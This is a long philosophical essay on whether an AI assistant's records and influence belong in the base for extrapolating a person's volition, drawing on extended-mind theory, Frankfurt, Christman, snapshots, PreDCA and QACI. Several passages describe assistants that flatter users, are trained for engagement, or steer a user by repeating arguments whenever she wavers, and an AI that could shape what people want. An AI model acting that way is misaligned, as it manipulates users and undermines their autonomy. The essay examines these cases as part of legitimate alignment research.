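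Some theorists avoid the yes-or-no question. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) draws on philosophers who think cognition always involves both a person and their surroundings, so the useful question is how far a given process is distributed between them. It gives the example of actors who kept a huge number of roles in mind using props, diagrams and positions on stage. These aids worked nothing like memory, but the actors couldn't have managed without them. This may well be the best description of how people think, but an AI choosing an extrapolation base still has to decide how to treat Mara's charity ranking. It could give the ranking partial weight, but it would need a rule for turning a degree of integration into a weight.

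### Skills that leave the person

Clark and Rupert both assume that tools add to what people can do. Loock (2024), in *The Extracted Mind*, suggests that advanced tools may instead take mental states, processes and skills out of a person. In Loock's account, a technology captures a skill, mimics it and then replaces it, and people stop exercising the skill themselves. Loock holds that thinking normally stays within the person but can leave, and that his "extraction criteria" override the conditions for extension where they apply.

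Loock's account fits the way Mara chooses charities fairly well. She told the assistant what she cared about, it made the comparisons she would otherwise have made, and after several Decembers she no longer compares charities at all. The account fits Otto badly, because his illness was already taking his memory and the notebook made up for some of the loss.

Clark says in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that people have always built hybrid thinking systems, but he doesn't think every such system is good. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of *extended cognitive hygiene*, habits that ensure the thinking people delegate strengthens the thinking they keep. Researchers who use an AI to convert units still make the intellectual judgments themselves, but those who have it summarise a body of papers may be handing over the reading and synthesis that their judgment depends on.

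Cognitive hygiene shows that extraction is avoidable, but this doesn't fully answer Loock, whose claim is about what people mostly do. The two accounts are also hard to tell apart from the outside, because Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an extender partly by the benefit a person loses when it is taken away, and someone whose skill a tool has replaced would lose something too. The difference is whether the person still takes part. Mara takes part when she asks about her father's medication and compares the answer with what the doctor told her, but she doesn't take part in ranking the charities.

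### The assistant as a witness

Critics first made most of these arguments about notebooks and calculators. AI assistants give them another, because using one can be a lot like asking a person. Philosophers call it *testimony* when someone believes something because another person told them, as a juror believes a witness or a traveller believes a stranger's directions.

Otto's entry is already there before he opens the notebook, but Mara's assistant composes most of its answers when she asks, and might answer differently if she worded the question differently. It also adapts to her, so the way it presents a point today may depend on how she reacted to a similar one last month. Its training gave it aims that a company chose, such as being helpful or avoiding certain topics. Otto needs to ask only whether he wrote the entry down correctly and whether anyone has changed it since. Mara also has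 reason to ask why the assistant is telling her something and whether it would tell someone else the same thing, as she would with a witness.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through the dilemma about automatic trust. It holds that such trust is the main way teams of people and AI fail, so for someone who uses a language model well, the model "is consulted, not extended". This argument covers careful users but is of little help with those who accept whatever they read. The comparison with testimony covers both, because a gullible juror is still listening to a witness. So the case for calling the assistant a witness should rest on how it produces its answers rather than on how warily people treat them.

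Clark and Chalmers could reply that an agent can still hold another person's beliefs. Nell Wooden was an agent, and John Wooden relied on her for names. But when Nell told him that the man walking towards them was called Bill, she was supplying something he had once known or would have accepted without question. If she had told him to drop a player, she would have been giving her opinion. An assistant does both without separating them in its replies.

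Some of what an assistant produces is neither a stored record nor testimony. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) imagine someone at a conference who is struggling to describe the writing of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The speaker recognises it as the word they needed, rather than accepting a claim on the colleague's authority. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that existing theories of extended cognition don't properly capture what generative AI does, and propose a new category, "midtended" cognition.

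Mara may have had such moments. Suppose the assistant wrote that she seemed less afraid of the care home than of her father thinking she had given up on him, and she saw at once that this was true. It would be a bit strange to call that advice, but the critics don't need a special rule for it, because once she has recognised the fear as hers, it is in her head.

### Evidence and advice

If the assistant is only something Mara consults, none of its outputs belong in the extrapolation base. Mara's records would be facts about the world, like the position of the diamond, and the AI could still pass them on to the extrapolated Mara.

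An AI that treats a record as evidence has to ask how reliable it is. It could check the summary "father prefers a care home" against the conversation it came from and discard the summary if the two don't match. An AI that took the summary to be one of Mara's beliefs would probably correct it too, because extrapolation removes factual mistakes. The two approaches give different results when the record concerns what she wants. Suppose the assistant's files list malaria as a higher priority for Mara than the hospice. An AI that treats this as evidence will look for signs that she ever had that priority, find none, and work out her priorities from what she does care about. An AI that treats it as one of her wants will keep it unless something else she wants outweighs it.

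Critics of the extended mind view can still think an assistant is important to its user. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who disrupts an AI system while a person is reasoning with it owes a justification in proportion to the damage, even if the system is only scaffolding for the person's thinking. So Mara could reasonably complain if a company withdrew her assistant halfway through her decision about her father, whether or not the assistant is part of her mind.

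This view counts whatever is part of the person, so it includes advice that Mara has absorbed, such as the assistant's reasons for choosing the care home. Removing influence that a person has already absorbed is a separate proposal. The result can look arbitrary. If two people follow the same charity ranking, but one has memorised it and the other looks it up each December, only the first person's ranking would be in the base. This seems right if she has also thought about the ranking and could defend it, but less so if she has only memorised it.

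### Otto without his notebook

An AI that doesn't count Otto's notebook as part of his mind starts from a man who doesn't know where the museum is. That does little harm, because the AI supplies missing facts anyway. Leaving out the will he wrote down and forgot is more of a problem. But an AI that uses the notebook as evidence will tell the extrapolated Otto that he decided to leave his house to his niece, and why. If he is still fond of her, he will probably decide the same thing again.

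Suppose the illness has also taken away Otto's fondness for his niece. He now learns that he once loved her and wanted her to have the house. Learning that you used to want something doesn't make you want it again, as people find when they reread their teenage diaries. More knowledge would restore Otto's beliefs but might leave him indifferent to her.

The extended view doesn't obviously do better here. The entry counted as Otto's desire because he would accept it and act on it as soon as he read it. If he reads it and is indifferent, that condition is no longer met. So on the extended view, a wish still counts as his only if he would take it up on reading it, and he would probably reaffirm many such wishes if an AI just told him about them. The two views still differ over a wish that Otto would approve without hesitation but might drop if he thought the matter through afresh.

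Yudkowsky worried that some people with Alzheimer's disease, extrapolated alone, would not even want to be rescued, so he looked to other people's volitions as a remedy. He also suggested that humankind might one day require minds below some standard to grow up to it before choosing their own course, as a six-year-old might have to reach eighteen. Otto's niece, his doctors and everyone else could therefore want his earlier wishes honoured. But those wishes would then count because other people wanted them to, and other people might not. If they decided to restore him, they would also need to know what he was like before, and the notebook would be some of their best evidence.

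Mara is in much less danger than Otto. Without her assistant she would be a competent adult who is hazy about her father's medical history and has no opinion about malaria and the hospice. There would still be plenty to extrapolate from.

### Starting narrow and widening later

Even someone undecided between the two views might prefer to leave assistants out at first, as Yudkowsky's proposal does with animals. He warned that extras built into the first version of an extrapolation are harder to remove later than to add, and he wanted the starting procedure to avoid irreversible steps. If people who knew more and had thought longer concluded that their assistants were part of them, they could ask the AI to include the assistants.

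Including assistants in the starting point would be harder to undo, because their suggestions would then affect the decision about whether to keep them there. Otto's notebook contains arguments for keeping notebooks only if he writes them, but an assistant could produce good ones on request.

This argument may justify leaving out too many people. Arbital's article admits that the same reasoning would let the AI's builders extrapolate only themselves, because their extrapolated selves could add everyone else later if that turned out to be right. It answers that other living people could fairly object to being left out, whereas animals couldn't. Assistants are like animals in this respect, at least for now. Some users, though, might protest that the AI had extrapolated only part of them. This is a weaker complaint than being left out entirely, because the user is still included and can argue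 for the rest.

That answer assumes that what remains of the user would argue for widening the base, but a narrow base might leave out the part of the user that would have done so. Yudkowsky saw this danger with infants. A procedure that starts from a single infant considers nothing outside the infant unless something in the infant's own volition calls for it, and he doubted that an infant's mind contains any wish to become an adult human. Similarly, if someone has talked over every important choice with an assistant since she was eight, an AI that read only her brain might find few settled priorities and no particular wish to recover the ones she had worked out in those conversations.

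This objection isn't very strong for most people today. Mara knows that she has an assistant and roughly what she uses it for, and an extrapolated Mara who knew more would know exactly what the AI had left out. If one person couldn't ask, others might ask for her, as in Yudkowsky's remedy for infants. The remedy would fail if most people had handed over the same thing, such as the habit of asking what they owe to strangers, because too few people might be left to notice that it was missing.

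A wide base has the opposite fault, since it may contain something that would argue against ever narrowing it. Yudkowsky's measure of spread suggests a way to handle both faults. An AI could extrapolate Mara once with her assistant in the base and once without, and leave options open where the results differed. The results would probably match on what her father said on the walk, but might well differ on the hospice.

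## The view that a want is one's own if one endorses it and came by it in the right way

Supporters and critics of the extended mind thesis disagree about where a person's mind ends, but on either view an AI extrapolating the person's volition would start from whatever is in that mind. Some of what is in a mind is unwelcome. A woman who gave up smoking last year may still crave a cigarette every evening. The craving is plainly in her own head, and she would be glad to lose it. Suppose she has also spent a month planning with a friend to leave her job and open a bakery. The friend found the premises, worked out the costs and talked her out of a second loan, and the only copy of the plan is on the friend's laptop. Hardly anyone would say that the craving is more her own than the plan to open the bakery.

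So a person's will may not have the same limits as her mind. An AI could find out whether Mara accepts the assistant's contribution as her own and came by it in a way she could live with, rather than whether it is part of her mind. Philosophers developed both conditions while trying to explain what makes someone autonomous, that is, able to govern her own life.

They disagree about what other people contribute to that ability. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes accounts on which relationships help cause a person's autonomy from accounts on which they partly constitute it. This resembles the dispute over coupling and constitution, but we don't have to settle it to decide whether the plan for the bakery is the woman's own, because on either kind of account it can be hers even if her friend does much of the planning.

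### Wanting to have a want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared three drug addicts who have the same craving but different attitudes to it. The first hates his craving. He wants both to take the drug and not to take it, and he wants the second desire to win. When the craving wins, he feels overpowered. The second is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him.

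A desire to do something is a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires is a second-order one. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough to make it one's own. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving, to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. Unlike the doctor, the addict who hates his craving and the addict who loves it each want a particular desire to be the one that leads them to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, which is a different sense of "volition" from Yudkowsky's. Sider's summary, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as wanting a desire to be one's will.

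On this account, whether a desire is one's own does not depend on where it is located or who first suggested it. If an assistant gave the woman the idea of a bakery yesterday, and today she wants that idea to guide her, the desire is hers. Frankfurt accepted this, holding that how people come to identify with their desires makes no difference to whether the desires are their own. His view is harder to believe when that history is sinister.

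### How the want arose

John Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, describes a woman who discovers that she is so devoted to a revolutionary cause because somebody kidnapped and tortured her years ago, a memory she had suppressed. For Christman, if she would disown the devotion on learning this, she was not autonomous in holding it, however wholehearted she had been. Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that Christman starts from theories like Frankfurt's and adds the history of a person's beliefs and desires.

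A want is a person's own if she would not feel deeply alienated from it were she to reflect on it in light of how it developed. This condition is hypothetical, so she doesn't have to investigate her past to meet it. For Christman, a person is alienated from a want only if she feels it as an external force and needs to reject it and resist its effects. Someone who has mixed feelings about a want, or accepts it with indifference, isn't alienated from it.

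The judgement is about the want, not its history. Someone may think her parents raised her too strictly and still be content with how she turned out. Under an earlier version of the condition, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person was autonomous in a desire if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted it had she paid attention. A girl who fought every piano lesson and grew up to love music would have trouble meeting the earlier condition but could easily meet the later one. The later version suits extrapolation better, because people are often grateful for influences they once resisted.

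Mele, who has pressed Christman on these conditions, also devised a case in which two people endorse the same want but came by it differently. Ann works at philosophy for twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful thought, values many other things more. Their dean wants Beth to work as Ann does and, when persuasion fails, has experts secretly brainwash her to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as much as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her life whenever she thinks about it. By Frankfurt's standard, the wish to spend Sunday at her desk is as much Beth's own as it is Ann's. Most people would say that the wish is Ann's own but that the dean put it into Beth.

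Beth's case is a problem for Christman too. If she learns what the dean did, she will judge it by the values he gave her, and she may well be grateful to him. Christman therefore adds that the reflection cannot be the product of distorting factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that stops a person considering alternatives, or schooling that leaves little opportunity to raise questions. Brainwashing surely belongs on this list, so Beth's gratitude would not count in the dean's favour.

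### The filter inside CEV

CEV contains something like both conditions. The clause *extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* limits Fred's volition to desires he would want counted. In Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI finds out whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out his extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky gives two versions of Fred's hostility to Steve. In the first, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Like the addict who hates his craving, he doesn't endorse the desire, so Frankfurt's test is enough to exclude it. In the second, Fred hates Steve and has made up a better reason for killing him. He endorses this desire, so Frankfurt's test would not exclude it. It fails the other condition, that he came by it in the right way, because he would disown it if he learned where it came from.

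The filter also helps distinguish between influences. CEV cannot exclude a want merely because somebody else influenced it, but Yudkowsky allows that people's extrapolated volition might judge some social forces not worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The filter gives a reason to treat the show differently from a friend, since people might well disown the show's effect on them and be glad of the friend's. They might react either way to an AI assistant's influence.

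It is less clear whether the present Fred or a better-informed Fred judges which of his desires should count. Yudkowsky writes of things that people wouldn't want to want if they knew more and thought faster, which suggests the better-informed Fred. But the AI has to construct that Fred from the present one, who already has opinions about which of his desires should count. If an assistant has shaped those opinions, it has also influenced which desires are counted.

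### Mara's three cases again

Mara's notes include a resolution she has forgotten, never to decide anything about her father while exhausted. Frankfurt's account has to be loosened to cover it, because nobody can want to be moved by a resolution she doesn't remember. But if Mara read it tonight, she would probably want it to guide her, and nothing in its history would put her off, since she made it herself after deciding something badly on a bad night. On this looser account the resolution is hers, although it lies outside her head.

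Suppose the assistant recorded that Mara prefers not to discuss money, which it inferred from her changing the subject twice. She might read this entry and recognise herself, or she might say that she was just tired both times. A rule requiring past endorsement would exclude the entry either way, because she had never seen it. Under Christman's condition, the AI would keep the entry if she recognised herself in it and drop it if she didn't.

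Mara is content to give according to the assistant's list of charities, but it doesn't follow that she endorses each choice on it. Asked whether she wants to be someone who puts malaria above the hospice, she would have no view, which makes her a bit like the wanton on this one question. If she learned that the assistant ranked malaria higher because the money saves more children there, she might adopt that priority on the spot. If she learned that it had wrongly recorded the hospice as lying outside her town, she would move the hospice up.

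Requiring endorsement also deals with a puzzle for the critics' view, which counts a ranking as part of a person if she has memorised it but not if she looks it up each December. Memorising a list involves no more endorsement than looking it up, so two people who have never thought about the ranking are in the same position, wherever they keep it.

Mara's leaning towards the care home is the reverse of the forgotten resolution. It is in her head, so every view that goes by location includes it. She also finds the reasons convincing and wants to act on them, which satisfies Frankfurt's condition. Whether the leaning meets Christman's condition depends on what happened during those six weeks. If the transcripts show the assistant raising what any sensible friend would have raised, such as the stairs and the two falls, she would hardly mind. If they show that it mentioned the falls whenever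 she wavered, because its training had rewarded it for bringing conversations to a settled conclusion, she might feel that it had pushed her into the leaning. Or she might resent the pressure but, having pictured her father at the foot of the stairs, still think he ought to move. In that case the leaning is her own, as the strictly raised child's character is the child's own.

### Tampering, helping and taking over

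Writers on the extended mind have mostly approached these questions through cases of interference. Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while Otto sleeps. On the extended view, the intruder has changed one of Otto's beliefs without touching him. The intruder could change a want in the same way, by altering the entry about Otto's will so that a nephew inherited the house. Otto would read the entry and sign the will. A defender of the extended view who had given up the past endorsement condition would have to say that Otto came to want this overnight. By Christman's condition he never did, because he would reject the entry if he learned who had written it.

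It is sometimes acceptable to alter someone's extended mind without asking. Clowes and colleagues give the example of an app that supplies facts about women's basketball. Its maker finds and fixes a bug that produces wrong answers. This changes what users believe without their consent, but they expect such corrections and would have reason to complain if the maker left the error in place. Unlike Otto, they would accept the change on learning of it. This reasoning applies less well to changes in priorities. A company might regard an update that gave more weight to lives saved per pound as an improvement to how its assistant ranks charities, but Mara can want accurate facts without welcoming that update.

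In the introduction to *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024), Heinrichs describes the philosopher Neil Levy's claim that the moral reasons for and against interfering with a person's tools are the same as those for and against interfering with their brain. Heinrichs adds that both can matter morally while differing in other ways, such as whether they require cutting into the skull. Karina Vold and Xinyuan Liao have a chapter in the collection on ownership and neuroprosthetics, devices that work with the nervous system, and Heinrichs points to the discussion of their work when he raises what makers owe patients after they stop supporting an implant. A want can be one person's own even if someone else owns, in that legal or commercial sense, the system that stores it. The company may own every server that holds Mara's resolution, and be able to delete it, without the resolution being any less hers.

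A tool can also preserve wants that a person is trying to give up. Clowes and colleagues describe someone who goes on a diet while special offers and an unrequested pizza keep tempting him, all from an AI extender that learned his tastes from years of takeaways. He is in the position of the reluctant addict, except that part of the craving is now outside him. The extender's record of his past is accurate, but an AI that extrapolated from it would work against the change he is trying to make.

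Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, argue that what makes up a thinking system and what makes up an agent are separate but related questions. They imagine two people who use AI in moral life. Riku cares how other people feel but can't read it in their faces. A smart helmet identifies their feelings for him, and he becomes able to respond as he always wished to. Sari is tired of the effort of being good and buys a "moral enhancer" to make the demanding decisions for her. Her conduct stays admirable, but she comes to feel that its prompts are not "genuinely hers", and she loses the motivation to follow them.

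Riku with his helmet and Sari with her enhancer look much alike as thinking systems, but Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to count the helmet as part of what makes Riku an agent, and to see Sari as an agent held back by a device. They suggest starting from the capacities an agent needs, such as being able to deliberate about moral reasons and act on the result, and counting whatever supplies those capacities as part of the agent. That explains the difference, but so does endorsement. Riku already had the want, and the helmet helps him carry it out, whereas Sari handed over the choosing and then could not recognise what came back. Outside support is easier to count as a person's own when it strengthens a will she already has than when it does the willing for her.

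Sari at least noticed. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou use Frankfurt's addicts to ask whether people can fully own a plan that an assistant has accurately predicted for them or already carried out. They also point out that behaviour shapes preferences as well as following from them. If so, a person may come to approve of what her assistant does for her partly because it has been doing it. After a few more Decembers, Mara might sincerely say that malaria is her cause.

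### When the assistant helps with the endorsing

On the present evidence, Mara's leaning towards the care home counts as hers because she approves of it. But last Thursday she asked the assistant whether she really thought the move was right or was just worn out. It reviewed her reasons, raised the best objection it could find and helped her answer it, which left her sure of her view. So the assistant had a part in her approval as well as in the want. An AI could check that approval by finding out whether she is happy with how she reflected, but she may have talked that over with the assistant too.

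Frankfurt's account faces a regress. Second-order desires are themselves desires, so if a want needs approval, the approval seems to need approving too. Frankfurt later compared the problem to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could check it forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. This reply assumes that the checks can catch mistakes. If Mara adds up the column on a faulty calculator and then checks it on the same calculator, she will get the same total every time and grow more confident for no good reason.

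Gerald Dworkin required that nothing influence a person's identification with her desires in a way that made the identification itself alien to her. Vice (1999) quotes him in *Personal Autonomy*, and argues that even meeting this requirement and reflecting critically isn't enough for autonomy. Christman says that his own ban on distorting factors prevents a regress, because torture and drugs disqualify a reflection without anyone having to reflect on them further. An assistant is harder to classify. A good one makes it easier to consider alternatives, whereas intimidation makes it harder, but a flattering one may distort a person's reflection. Schiller and colleagues note that language models tend to flatter their users and that developers can train them to keep people engaged. If an assistant found good grounds by Friday for whatever Mara leaned towards on Monday, it would guarantee that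 she approved of the want she ended up with, even though it didn't determine which want that was. That seems close enough to what Christman rules out.

Reflection can be distorted even when all of it happens within the person. We don't trust a judgement made under heavy sedation just because every part of it happened in the patient. So someone who holds the extended view can't show that Mara's reflection needs no checking by replying that the assistant is part of her and she therefore did all the reflecting.

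Applying CEV's filter to itself doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might settle at different end points, each optimal by its own standard, and this doesn't much worry him as long as the result is a nice place to live. But Mara might approve of reflecting with an assistant if she has one and of reflecting alone if she doesn't. Consistency on reflection could not determine which Mara the AI should begin with, so something outside the process has to settle the starting point.

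### Some reflection without the assistant

The simplest rule would be to count a want as endorsed only if the person has reconsidered it at least once without help. Mara could leave her phone at home and think about her father on the route they used to walk together. She might find that the leaning disappeared by the second mile. The rule is easy to follow, and it would exclude approval that lasts only as long as the conversation.

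She would still remember the assistant's arguments on the walk. Reflecting without the assistant doesn't undo what it has already contributed, so it is a better test of whether she depends on the assistant than of whether the assistant has distorted her thinking.

People do not always judge themselves best alone. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, whose hero is in love with his cousin Sue while still married to somebody else. Jude, who had a strict Christian upbringing, reflects on his feelings and concludes that they are only a friend's concern for a relative. His cold sweats and jealousy are better evidence of what he feels than his reflection is. A perceptive friend might have helped him recognize the love as his own, but a rule that relied on his unaided reflection to decide which feelings were his own would have excluded it.

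The rule would be hardest on the people who most need support. Otto cannot weigh his wishes properly if he has forgotten many of them, and Riku without his helmet would be reflecting on social situations he had misread. Making an exception for them would require deciding how much help is too much, which the rule was meant to avoid.

### Hearing how the want arose

The AI could instead apply Christman's condition directly and ask what Mara would think if she heard the whole story, including the part the assistant played in her approval. This lets her keep whatever she gained from the conversations and would stand by, without banning help. It also treats someone who thinks well with an assistant no worse than someone who thinks well alone.

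Mara's judgement may depend on how the history of her leaning is described to her. "It kept bringing up the falls" and "it made sure you didn't lose sight of the falls" could describe the same transcript, and she might disown her leaning after hearing the first and keep it after hearing the second. If her own assistant gives the description, the regress starts again. Part of the history may also be unavailable to her. Clowes and colleagues call a technology reflectively opaque when its users can't see how it works or what biases it contains. A transcript shows which arguments the assistant gave, but not why its training made those arguments likely.

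People also differ in how they feel about machines. A woman who despised AI might disown a good idea on hearing that it came from one, while an enthusiast would accept almost anything. Christman could say that they should consider the want in light of its history, not just their opinion of that history, but people find these hard to separate, so the results would partly measure attitudes to AI. Beth also remains a problem, because a person whose values an assistant had shaped deeply enough would hear the story and approve. The AI would need an independent account of distortion before it could discount her approval.

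### Agreement across different assistants

A faulty calculator can be caught by checking it against a different one, and Mara's endorsement could be tested in a similar way. The AI could count her endorsement if she would reach the same view after reflecting with any of several differently built assistants. A slant found only in one company's training would then show up as a difference between the views she would reach. This test wouldn't require her to reflect alone, so it would suit Otto and Riku, and it wouldn't depend on her hearing a fair account of her own past.

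However, different assistants aren't fully independent checks, because their makers train them on much of the same text and often by similar methods. If they all slightly favour professional care over care at home, Mara would lean towards professional care each time. She would also lean that way if the reasons for professional care were simply good, so she can't tell from the assistants' agreement whether they share a slant or the argument is sound.

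The test is also hard to run. A person can't live the same six weeks four times, so the AI would need a very accurate model of her to predict how each set of conversations would have gone. And some wants would fail the test even though nobody would think of them as alien. The woman with the bakery might have become a teacher if she had spent that month with a different friend. People's decisions on close questions often depend on whom they happened to talk to, and those decisions are still their own.

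An AI could avoid that last mistake by treating disagreement between assistants as evidence of spread, not as proof that a want isn't the person's own. Suppose Mara still favours the care home after her walk and isn't troubled by the transcripts, but would have chosen paid help at home if she had used another company's assistant. Her leaning would be her own, and she would be entitled to act on it. But the AI would have much weaker grounds for saying that a wiser Mara would want the same thing, so it should leave the choice open.

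## The view that volition should be read from the person as they would be without the AI

Mara may approve of a want only because her assistant helped her approve of it. An AI that extrapolated everyone's volition would have the same problem on a larger scale, since it could influence what billions of people want, including what they want from it. Some researchers would avoid this by relying on wants the AI can't have influenced, such as those people had before it existed.

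In these proposals, "the AI" is the system that would do the extrapolating, and nobody has built it. Mara's assistant is a different system, and it has already been influencing her for four years. A method that excludes the extrapolating system's influence may still include all of the assistant's.

### Why the AI can't just predict what people will think

Arbital gives two reasons against having an AI predict what people will think after a thousand more years of civilisation and act on that prediction. The AI's own actions would affect what people came to think. And if the AI did nothing, people might go wrong by themselves, for instance by trying to improve their brains and accidentally leaving everyone in a permanent blissful stupor.

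Suppose the AI predicts that in ten years Mara will be glad her father moved into care. If its own encouragement is what makes her glad, it could equally have predicted that she would be glad he stayed at home, and encouraged that instead. Either prediction would come true. Yudkowsky faced a version of this problem in 2004. He wanted an AI to look ahead for things that future people would value and that present choices threatened, but the AI's output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still working out how to order the steps so that the calculation wouldn't loop forever.

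Imagining the person without the AI addresses only the first of Arbital's reasons. Arbital says the second requires a standard for which directions of change are valid, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. So a proposal of this kind needs a starting point that the AI can't influence and a rule for which changes from that point are valid.

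### A snapshot taken before the AI acts

A snapshot is a record of people's minds at one moment before the AI acts. Suppose the AI takes a snapshot on the first of March and uses it from then on as its evidence of what people want. If the AI persuades Mara the next day that she would like to spend her life collecting stamps, the snapshot doesn't change, so the AI gains nothing by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

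The AI might still persuade Mara of things. If Mara as she was on 1 March would, on reflection, have been pleased to discover stamps, the AI has a reason to tell her about them. But it can't justify persuading her by pointing out that she now likes stamps.

A snapshot can freeze people's opinions or only the starting point of the extrapolation. Freezing opinions would hold Mara to whatever she happened to think that day, while freezing only the starting point lets the AI work out what Mara, as she was that day, would want if she knew more. The second is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he started from the people alive today. In Arbital's similar account, the word "right" refers to the extrapolated volition of the brain the speaker has at the time, so altering the brain later doesn't change what the speaker was talking about.

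A lot depends on the date of the snapshot. One from last night would include Mara's leaning towards the care home, along with whatever the assistant contributed to it. One from seven weeks ago would show her firmly against the move. One from five years ago would show her before she had ever used the assistant, but also before her father's fall. Older snapshots are also harder to obtain. Nobody scanned Mara's brain five years ago, so the AI would have to reconstruct her from letters, photographs and other people's memories. For any date in the last four years, some of its best evidence would be the assistant's notes.

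### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

The AI could instead work out what people would want in a world where it never ran, by modelling their minds at some later date, say ten years on. Unlike the people in a snapshot, they would have gone on living, arguing and changing their minds, without any influence from the AI.

It is hard to say what the world without the AI contains, and different versions of it would give different answers about what the person wants. Perhaps governments banned such machines, in which case people there are probably more cautious than real people. Perhaps a power cut kept engineers from switching the AI on until the next morning. Or perhaps a rival company launched a similar AI a month later, and people spent ten years under its influence.

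The AI would also have to predict ten years of history. Small events have large effects on a society, so the AI's predictions would soon become too uncertain to settle particular questions. It might still predict broad trends, much as scientists can predict some features of a decade's climate without forecasting the weather on a given day. Assistants and other machines would make prediction harder, because working out exactly what a clever program will decide can take about as much computing as running it. In Yudkowsky's terms, the result would have a lot of spread.

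The AI could remove assistants from the imagined world too. Mara would then have made up her own mind about her father, talked to a sister, or put off thinking about it. Removing only Mara's assistant would leave her out of place in a society built around them. Her pupils and colleagues use assistants as well, so removing everyone's would also change her school and much of what she read and heard. Her life would then have been fairly different, and it isn't clear why the real Mara should be bound by what this imagined Mara wants.

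Arbital's second reason applies fully here. People in a world without the AI might still become cruel or stupid, or fall for a demagogue, so being free of its influence doesn't make them right.

### PreDCA: looking for whoever could have prevented the AI

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, proposed Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), a scheme in which the AI finds the people it should serve by looking at its own origins. Suppose an engineer named Ada starts the AI one evening. If she had gone home instead, the AI would not exist, so she is one of its precursors. Neither a child conceived next year nor a person the AI creates can be a precursor.

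Informally, an agent H is a precursor of the AI G if H could have acted in some way that would have kept G from ever running. H needn't have been at all likely to act that way, so Ada counts even if she would never have considered going home early.

To apply this, the AI needs a way to find agents in the world. Kosoy uses a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which treats everything that happens, including what goes on in a person's head, as the running of programs. The AI can tell whether the world contains a program by checking whether the world would look different if the program gave a different result. For example, if 17 plus 25 came to 43, the display on a shopkeeper's calculator would change, so the world contains a program that adds them. The AI then works out which programs are agents and what goals each agent has.

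For any goal, the AI finds the fraction of randomly chosen courses of action that would serve the goal at least as well as what the program actually does. The smaller the fraction, the higher the program's score. If the fraction is one in 1,024, the score is 10, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The AI then subtracts the length of the shortest exact description of the goal. Without this step, a stone would look like a very capable agent because it would score highly on the goal of lying exactly where it lies. If a goal has a short description and the program serves it well, it is probably the program's goal.

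The AI considers many hypotheses about what the universe is like, and for each one it takes these steps:

1. It lists its precursors.
2. If any of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an AI that people had already built, it throws the hypothesis out.
3. It works out which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. It combines what those humans want, and pursues that.

The second step deals with the possibility that a very capable AI takes seriously the idea that it lives in a simulation run by something hostile. The simulator could have prevented the AI from existing, so it would qualify as a precursor, and the AI would end up serving it.

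PreDCA reads the goals of human precursors as they were before the AI existed. If the AI later changes those people, it still serves the goals they had before. PreDCA is therefore a kind of snapshot, with a rule for whose goals it includes. The definition fails when a hypothesis already makes it certain that Ada starts the AI, because supposing that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis and the mathematics gives no usable answer. Kosoy suggests using slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Ada's choice open.

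Nobody has built PreDCA. Kosoy has said that its definition of precursors might contain major conceptual holes, and that she had no concrete plan for distinguishing humans from other precursors. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research behind PreDCA, uses a new name for the scheme, Physicalist Superimitation. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's application for funding to hire a researcher, lists it as one candidate for an AI alignment method that could be mathematically proved to work.

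### QACI: asking a past person a different question

Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, doubted whether mathematics like Kosoy's would pick out the right part of a person's mind. Her alternative, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses a person's answers instead of trying to read their goals.

Suppose that before anyone builds the AI, a woman named Noor opens a computer file, the "question". She works for an agreed interval, perhaps a day, and saves a second file, the "answer". The question might be just a long string of random characters, chosen to be unique so that a powerful AI could later find the one place in history where that string occurred. The builders then give the AI a goal that depends on what Noor would have written if the question had been something else, such as "What should this AI do about care homes?"

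The original question is q and the original answer is a. For any new question q′, QACI(q′) is whatever would have replaced a if q′ had replaced q.

The AI therefore has to cut the question out of the world, put another in its place and work out what follows. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a mathematical "carver" for doing this. Given a world and a piece of data in it, the carver produces a way of finding the matching piece in any other world, a record of everything else in the original world, and a way of combining that record with different data. Most of the many possible cuts give meaningless results when applied to another world. The hope is that the sensible ones agree often enough to be distinguishable from the rest.

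Leake and Persson write out the whole construction as mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*. The reasoning behind it is easier to follow in Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, a conversation between cartoon characters.

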